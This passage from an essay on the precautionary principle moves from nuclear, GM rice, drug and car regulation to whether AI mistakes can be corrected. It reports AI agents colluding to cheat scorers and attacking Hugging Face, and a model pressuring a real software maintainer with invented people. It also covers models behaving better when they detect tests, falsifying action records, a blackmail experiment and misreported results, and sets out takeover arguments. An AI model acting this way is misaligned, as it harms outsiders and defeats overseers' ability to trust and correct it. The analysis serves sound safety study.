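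The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on how a Germany that kept its reactors is modelled and on the money value given to a death.

The conclusion that the closures cost more than they saved is harder to overturn. If the true cost was €3 billion a year, the bottom of the range, closing ten reactors would break even if it removed a 1 percent yearly chance of a €300 billion accident, or one such accident in every thousand years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for more than 14,000 years in total, with two accidents on anything like that scale. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, but the true rate would have to be about seven times the observed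 one before the closures paid off.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and replaced them with fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. People then used less power, including for heating. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared deaths in cold weather across 21 cities where prices had risen by different amounts. It attributed about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

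That comparison is less well supported than the finding about cold weather. The Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a brief on the study, counts 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, or about 1,360 in all. The shutdown caused more deaths than that only if the result for the 21 cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population, also applies to the rest of the country. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), omits the comparison.

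Most of the accident's toll came from the evacuation, which was a precaution. Staying put would have exposed people to more radiation, so the 130 projected deaths do not show that the evacuation was a mistake. High prices caused the winter deaths, so the government could perhaps have prevented many of them by helping people pay their heating bills, even with every reactor closed.

### Vitamin A rice

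Lack of vitamin A blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months of losing their sight, according to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. Golden Rice is genetically modified so that its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists published the first version in 2000.

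Wesseler and Zilberman's *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) studies the delay in India. Using a model related to the two-period example above, they calculated that waiting made sense only if officials believed the rice would do at least $199 million of harm a year. They also estimated that the delay had led to the loss of 1,424,000 years of life since 2002. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* repeats this figure in its case against the opponents.

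The estimate depends on India having had a usable crop in 2002. The first version of golden rice contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer version did not appear until 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to get good yields, so opposition could not explain the whole delay. In 2017, Indian scientists led by Haritha Bollinedi reported that when they bred one form of the trait into Swarna, a popular Indian variety, the plants were stunted and yielded poorly. If farmers could not have had a good variety until 2012, most of the lost life years would disappear from the estimate.

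In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered some of their critics and stood by their conclusion that misguided regulation had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years. They may be right about later years and other countries, but a fair estimate would count losses only from when a variety was ready to plant, and would leave out children whom vitamin capsules or a better diet would have helped anyway.

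The start of the delay is easier to date in the Philippines, where regulators permitted commercial growing of the rice in July 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, according to PhilRice (2024), the state institute that helped develop the crop. The judges reasoned that conflicting scientific views created "potentially severe and grave threats", and barred planting until the agencies submitted proof of safety. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged the rice safe to eat. The court later upheld its ban for lack of "full scientific certainty", the Philippine Daily Inquirer reported.

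The ruling applies a strong precautionary principle, and it invites Sunstein's objection, since withholding the rice also endangers health. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the ruling in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Philippine regulators remain open to other modified rice. In April 2026 they approved a variety enriched with iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology.

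### Drugs approved too early and too late

Thalidomide is the best-known case of haste in medicine, and it led to the law whose delays economists have studied most. The German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In December 1960 a British doctor wrote to a medical journal about nerve damage in patients taking it. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned that the drug was causing birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany within days. By then it had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

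In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held up approval of thalidomide for more than a year. She wanted better evidence about nerve damage and did not know that the drug caused birth defects. By the FDA's count, only 17 American children were affected. The delay protected people from a danger she had not foreseen, which is the kind of benefit that people who argue for waiting expect from it.

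In 1962 Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman projected from the earlier years that the old rate would have continued without the law. He then estimated what patients would have gained from the missing drugs and subtracted what they saved by buying fewer ineffective ones. He estimated that the law left patients worse off overall, by an amount equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases.

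Critics objected that drug development was slowing everywhere. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed an equivalent law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On that evidence, the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug, but something else explains the rest of the decline.

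Critics also complained that counting new drugs gives a minor variation on an old sedative the same weight as a cure. Peltzman may have underrated what the law achieved, too. When the FDA applied the new standard to 3,443 products already on sale, it found 1,051 ineffective. His study is decent evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but much weaker evidence about how many people died as a result.

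Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked how strict a trial should be for each disease. By convention, a trial gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Raising that limit lets through more ineffective drugs, while lowering it rejects more effective ones or requires larger, slower trials. They weighed the harm from an ineffective drug's side effects against the harm to patients who go without an effective one, and searched for the limit with the lowest expected harm.

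For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. That is about ten times as lenient as the convention, which is therefore far too cautious for these patients. For prostate cancer, which many men survive for years, the best threshold was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the convention is slightly too lax.

These figures rest on the assumption that, before its trial begins, a new drug has an even chance of working. If most candidates fail, the threshold should be stricter. The model also leaves out how companies would react. If a quarter of worthless drugs for pancreatic cancer could pass, more companies might submit them.

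Medical records show harm from early approval, but researchers have to estimate the harm from late approval with a model. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) compares the two in years of life. It examines a 1992 law that let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in exchange for faster decisions. Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. This supports reviewing the evidence from completed trials faster, but it does not show that companies could safely have run smaller trials.

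### Driverless cars

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, estimated in advance how many lives would be lost by delaying driverless cars. It compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. The comparison covered 500 imagined futures that differed in how quickly the cars improved and spread. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives than allowing the cars earlier, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

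Early release saves more lives in Kalra and Groves's analysis partly because they assume that self-driving cars learn from driving, so the cars improve faster when more are on the road. They also assume that the public tolerates the crashes. Cars 10 percent safer than human drivers would still kill nine people for every ten that humans would have killed, and those nine may not be among the ten. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had struck her. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, abandoned the robotaxi business the following year. If one crash can stop a whole fleet, releasing cars early could slow their spread.

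Waymo expanded more gradually. The company reported that by September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, with roughly 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo chose the cities and did the analysis itself. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles was still too few to compare deaths.

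These results put Waymo's cars near the safety level that RAND's cautious policy requires. They also show that there were more options than RAND compared, since a company can put a few hundred cars on the road early, learn from them and expand as the record improves. Gans recommends this approach when harm is recoverable and people learn about the harm mainly through use. The results don't show that caution was right, because nobody knows how safe a larger and earlier fleet would have become.

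### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898 and the first about CFCs, the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans, to 1974. A reasonable date for leaded petrol is 1925, when doctors warned an American government conference that it would poison the public. Several workers making the additive had died the year before.

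| Hazard | Early warning | Action | Delay | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | British dust rules, 1931; British ban, 1999 | 33 years; 101 years | Hundreds of thousands of deaths |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | First US limits, 1973; last country to stop, 2021 | 48 years; 96 years | 824 million IQ points in the United States |
| Thalidomide | December 1960 | Withdrawal in West Germany, November 1961 | 11 months | About 10,000 children |
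| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | Up to 10 percent more skin cancer around 2060 |

The asbestos figure, from edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, covers mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling the fibres. It is the total harm, only part of which earlier action would have prevented. A Dutch analysis by Heerings (1999) estimates that part for the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. A ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The rest had already inhaled the fibres or would have been exposed to them in existing buildings. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so people kept dying from it long after the bans.

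*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) combines blood tests, records of petrol use and earlier studies of lead and intelligence to estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. The estimate depends on those earlier studies having separated the effect of lead from that of poverty, which often accompanies lead exposure. Keeping lead out of petrol would have sacrificed fairly little, because engineers in the 1920s already knew that adding alcohol stopped engines from knocking, as lead did.

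The response to CFCs is the closest thing to a success on this list. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and later tightened it several times.

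*Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements* (Slaper et al., 1996) modelled skin cancer rates with and without limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Rates would have quadrupled by 2100 with no limits and doubled under the original 1987 Montreal Protocol. Under the 1992 version, they would peak at almost 10 percent above normal around 2060. The first agreement was far too weak, but governments had time to strengthen it. These estimates assume that people's habits, including how much time they spend in the sun, do not change.

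### How many alarms were false

Critics of precaution have long argued that for every hazard like asbestos, regulators have needlessly restricted dozens of harmless products. The European Environment Agency looked for such cases for its 2001 report and invited industry to suggest some, but found none it thought suitable. For the report's second volume, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, most of them from four publications, and checked each against reviews by scientific bodies.

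| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Regulation traded one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four mistaken precautions were restrictions on saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food to kill germs, the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra corn in case a crop disease came back. The first two held back a product, while in the other two officials did too much. The vaccination campaign did more harm than any of the other three, and the epidemic it was meant to prevent never came. Doctors had vaccinated 40 million Americans when officials stopped the campaign after reports of a rare paralysing disease. By mid-December there were 107 cases of that disease, six of them fatal.

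Hansen and Tickner's count can't support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their test requires high confidence, defined as at least 67 percent, so it excludes 32 unsettled cases, although regulators may have restricted a harmless product in many of them. Without those cases, there are 4 false alarms and 28 real risks. If all 32 involved harmless products that were regulated, there would be 36 false alarms. False alarms could therefore make up anything from an eighth to more than half of these cases.

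In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) replied to an earlier version of the study and disputed the 28 as well. He objected that Hansen and colleagues called risks real on weak grounds, for example by treating a deliberately pessimistic assumption in a regulation as the true value, or a disputed statistical association as cause and effect. Their list of real risks includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which the FDA regards as safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so that others could try.

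The tally counts Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, as an unregulated alarm because no government acted against it. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Later research found no such effect, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again. The tally does not include the thirty years that American women went without an approved drug for the condition.

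The two most expensive delays that economists have measured involved genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. Hansen and Tickner list genetically modified organisms as unsettled. They put nuclear power among the cases where critics had considered only part of the risk, because waste and high costs also counted against it. Those problems help explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, but they do not rebut the later German study, which allowed for accidents and waste and still found that closing reactors did more harm than good.

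When missed warnings do far more harm than false alarms, even a good policy produces many false alarms, so a small number of them may mean that regulators are waiting too long to intervene. Hansen and Tickner argue that agencies miss more real dangers because they work hard to avoid false alarms.

### What the record leaves out

Almost all of these cases attracted attention because they turned out badly. The European Environment Agency says that most of the cases in its reports are warnings that people ignored, and economists who study the cost of delay look for delays that did harm. Suppose history contained 20 missed warnings and 20 false alarms, and investigators noticed 18 of the missed warnings but only two of the false alarms. Anyone reading their reports would think that regulators hardly ever overreact.

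Good decisions are even harder to find. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is famous only because other countries approved it. If every regulator had refused, nobody would have known that the drug harms unborn children, and economists might now cite it as a useful sedative lost to bureaucracy. Decisions that rightly ignored a baseless warning also go unrecorded. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often precaution has been right.

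In these cases, the harm from holding back a safe product depended largely on what people used in its place. Hansen and Tickner observe that the long delay to food irradiation did little harm because better hygiene could also keep food safe, whereas Germany replaced its reactors largely with coal. When a product was harmful, much depended on how quickly the damage showed and whether it stopped when people stopped using the product. Thalidomide's effects appeared within months of use, and doctors traced them to a single drug, but asbestos use spread for decades before its victims fell ill.

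No technology in these studies could have ended civilisation, so the studies provide no evidence of how people handle a danger that leaves no chance to learn from the first disaster. CFCs probably came closest. Newman and colleagues (2009) estimated in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* that unchecked use would have destroyed two thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Even that loss would have happened slowly, leaving decades to respond.

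Ozone loss could have happened quickly. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does, and manufacturers chose chlorine for their products without knowing that the choice mattered to the ozone layer. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen remarked that they might have used bromine instead. He thought a catastrophic ozone hole would then have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry well enough to expect it.

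## Can mistakes with AI be corrected?

Mistakes with most technologies have been easier to correct than a mistake with bromine would have been. When boilers burst and early jet airliners broke up in the air, investigators found out why and engineers built safer ones. For this to work, people have to notice the failure, trace its cause, change the design and survive to try again. People who treat frontier AI as an exception think it could interfere with all of these.

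### Goals that nobody intended

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well on training tasks, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Whatever earns a high score becomes more likely, so training can produce a system with a goal its developers never wanted. "Goal" here means only an outcome that the system keeps working towards when something gets in the way, whether or not it has anything like desires.

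The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents, each working in isolation, to do hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to get a passing score by cheating.

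About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Many already had the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents refused to take part, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI also found that its training of the main model involved had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during that training.

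Wijk and colleagues had to use AI systems that made mistakes for much of the reading, and they could not question the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded studying how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had its own incident that month. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

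Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They added facts to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would do harm. Yet even with sixteen added facts, it continued the attack in every replay. When the notes also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

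The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was invented were often poor. In 12 percent of its answers, it cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was simulated, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. All the bad arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued were arguments for carrying on. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task more than weighing the evidence, but they call their support for this indirect because they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

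The closest earlier technology to AI is probably a living organism released to do a job. In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, poisoned native predators and spread across the north of the country, and nobody has been able to remove them. The comparison understates how much control developers have over AI models, which follow instructions most of the time.

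A sceptic can reply that both incidents were badly run tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. OpenAI's exercises included 198 that none of its models had solved, and 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed came from that group. OpenAI also says that its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

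The fault also varies widely between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time and three other models between 0 and 13 percent. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants and found no confirmed instance of a model sabotaging safety research.

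All this is good evidence that careful developers can make such incidents much rarer. It doesn't refute the claim that AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend, since no one at either company wanted these attacks. But the unintended goals were close to the intended ones. The agents were trying to get a passing score or finish an exercise, and neither investigation found that a model had long-term plans of its own.

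### Good behaviour during tests

A crash test is informative because a car can't detect the test and behave differently. But by 2015, Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests and change its behaviour without anyone intending it. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained the model o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across their tests. But the model also recognised tests more often after the training, and when the researchers altered its reasoning to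 make it less likely to conclude it was being tested, covert actions became more common again.

UK AISI's results have the same ambiguity. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, never did. This could be a mistake that Anthropic corrected within months. However, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

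Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model would behave dangerously in real use, and a test catches nine in ten dangerous models. A pass then lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model recognises the test four times in five and then behaves well, a pass lowers the chance only to 17 percent.

Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it attempted the full attack in 32 percent. It might be more careful if it believed the targets were real. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person it had described as simulated, so a model's belief that its target is simulated is a poor excuse for an attack.

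Critics' more basic complaint is that many tests for misbehaviour are bad science. If the tests are unreliable, reassuring results are as doubtful as alarming ones. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, UK AISI itself said in July 2025 that studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users, often relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers kept closing off a model's other options until it tried blackmail. They defended this as a way to find out what a model might do under some conditions, which is weaker than showing what it will do. The later UK AISI study is much more rigorous because it changed one set of facts at a time and repeated each version 25 times.

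Volkswagen's critics avoided the problem by measuring emissions on the road, and AI developers can also examine how their models behave in real use. After four incidents in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was told it was in a simulation but was actually online, Anthropic searched its records for more. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

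But this kind of checking may become harder. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the problem in one of those incidents because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Road measurements also detect a fault only after the cars are on the road. Late detection was tolerable for Volkswagen's diesels because they did their damage gradually, and it would be tolerable for AI if the first failures outside the laboratory were small.

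### Looking inside the model

After an air crash, investigators can often find the part that broke. An AI developer can inspect every number in a model and still not know why the model did something, because no single number means anything by itself. Interpretability research tries to work out which patterns of activity inside a model represent which ideas, and how those patterns combine to produce an answer.

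Interpretability research has had real successes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model writes rhyming verse and found that it picks candidate rhymes before it begins the line. They confirmed this by suppressing the planned word, which made the model end the line differently. They also traced how it added two numbers, and found that one pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

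Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods can expose a bad goal. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. Anthropic also used interpretability before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to the suspicion of being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

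Researchers can therefore answer some specific questions about a model, but they cannot yet certify that it has no dangerous goal. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing. A search of the internals may also miss a goal that nobody thought to look for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model is not fixed, because it depends partly on how well people can see inside the model, which developers can improve.

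For now, investigators rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act. This reasoning was very useful in both 2026 incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of such falsification. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Written reasoning can still be incomplete. In a 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time.

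Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They could use it safely because they could observe its effects in large numbers of patients. This is a strong argument against requiring developers to understand an AI model completely before they release it. But a pill has the same effect in a trial as in a patient's home, whereas a model that can detect a trial may behave differently during it. The lack of an explanation then matters much more, because the test results are unreliable too.

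### The argument that there is only one try

People who accept everything so far could still disagree about whether developers would cope with accidents along the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the first serious accident with superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving no one to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by arguing that developers do not understand the AI they make, because they train a model instead of designing its parts. In their view, training on difficult tasks favours systems that keep pursuing a result despite obstacles, so very capable systems will act as if they want things, and those wants will be only loosely related to what the training rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had many children, but produced people who enjoy calorie-free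 sweeteners and use contraception.

Next they argue that almost any strange goal would be fatal to humans if something powerful enough pursued it. A superintelligence could be deadly without hating people, because it would have uses for the energy and materials that people need, and reason to prevent them from switching it off or building a rival. They also think it would win, though they say nobody can predict how, just as the Aztecs could not have predicted what Spanish guns would do.

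Finally, developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone. At some point they have to trust the same methods with a system that is strong enough and that, unlike every earlier system, would succeed if it attempted a takeover. A weaker system with the same bad goal may have had every reason to cooperate. If the methods fail on the stronger system, nobody will be left to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no one anywhere should build superintelligence with anything like present techniques.

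They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. No engineer, however skilled, could have rescued it once it had entered the atmosphere of Mars. NASA learned from the loss and sent other probes, but it could do so only because the failure had not killed its engineers.

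### Whether weaker systems teach enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must succeed the first time with a system that could kill everyone, but argues that they can learn useful things from earlier failures. In his view, less capable systems will cheat, deceive and cause accidents, and researchers can use those systems to test which remedies work.

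Events since then support the first half of his argument. Models have cheated and caused accidents, but the damage has been small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two with them, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei's company sells these models, but it also studies them closely, and he is arguing for slowing down, so the remark is unlikely to be a sales pitch.

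Developers are also acting on what they have learned. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is training models to stop when a task is impossible. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The same episode shows that a company can fail to act on a warning. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the company rebuilt a system that the agents had overloaded, but the managers in charge did not know about the messages, and the tests resumed.

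Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But if three years of progress can make that much difference, today's models may also be a poor guide to superintelligence. He may still be right that they are worth studying, since they can already plan, deceive and work together, and the models of 2023 could do little of that.

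How much the early failures have to teach depends on what happens if developers miss something. Suppose a superintelligence would have ten separate dangerous faults, and work on weaker systems gives developers a 90 percent chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that they fix all ten is

0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent.

If an AI has ten independent faults and developers have a 99 percent chance of fixing each one, they have about a 90 percent chance of fixing all ten. If a single remaining fault is enough to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, even learning a great deal from earlier mistakes may not prevent disaster. If monitoring and restricted access can contain most faults, developers don't have to find every one. Even a takeover attempt might serve as a warning, provided that AI becomes dangerous gradually enough for an early attempt to fail.

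The first steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument now rest largely on observation. Developers do not fully understand their models, some models continue a task despite clear evidence that they should stop, and training sometimes strengthens behaviour that nobody wanted. The evidence does not fully support the claim that a model's goals will be only loosely related to its training, because the agents in both incidents were pursuing things very close to what their training had rewarded.

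The claim that a superintelligence would have a use for everything people need, and would defeat them, is an extrapolation. Amodei is also extrapolating when he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but his forecast is much closer to what has already happened. By definition, nobody learns from a failure that kills everyone. Optimists and pessimists are both extrapolating when they predict whether smaller failures will have taught people enough by then. The most encouraging sign so far is that newer Anthropic models rarely attack outsiders in simulated exercises, but those models are also the most likely to suspect a test.

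## Is AI unusual in its speed, reach and spread?

Stronger AI models may arrive before developers have finished learning from today's. People who would treat AI as an exception therefore point to how fast it develops, as well as how many kinds of work it can do, how easily it spreads and how often the people who build it warn of disaster. Some earlier technologies had one or two of these features, and societies accepted several of those technologies without special restraint.

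### AI that helps to build AI

Nobody has achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, but AI already does a good deal of the work at the companies that might achieve it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, as Infobae (2026) notes, so better models may not explain the whole rise. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,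 some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's systems in May 2026. Each engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A more informative measure is a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model, in which the model has to make a small AI training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

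People are still better than AI models at deciding what to try. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded them by the standard it would apply to an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met that standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from the previous round, in which GPT-6 Astra set the output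 limit in an experiment so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. But the best score rose from 65 percent in October to about 82 percent in November, so this weakness may not last.

The two rejected papers mentioned earlier, by agents doing open-ended AI research, suggest the same thing. They scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Neither agent spent even half its budget. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that the sample is small and that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. A larger study compared 936 papers by AI agents with recent human ones. The agents' experiments were more rigorous, but only 20 percent of their papers introduced a new method, concept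 or problem, compared with 89 percent of the human papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*.

How much this lack of judgment matters depends on how much of the work requires it. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

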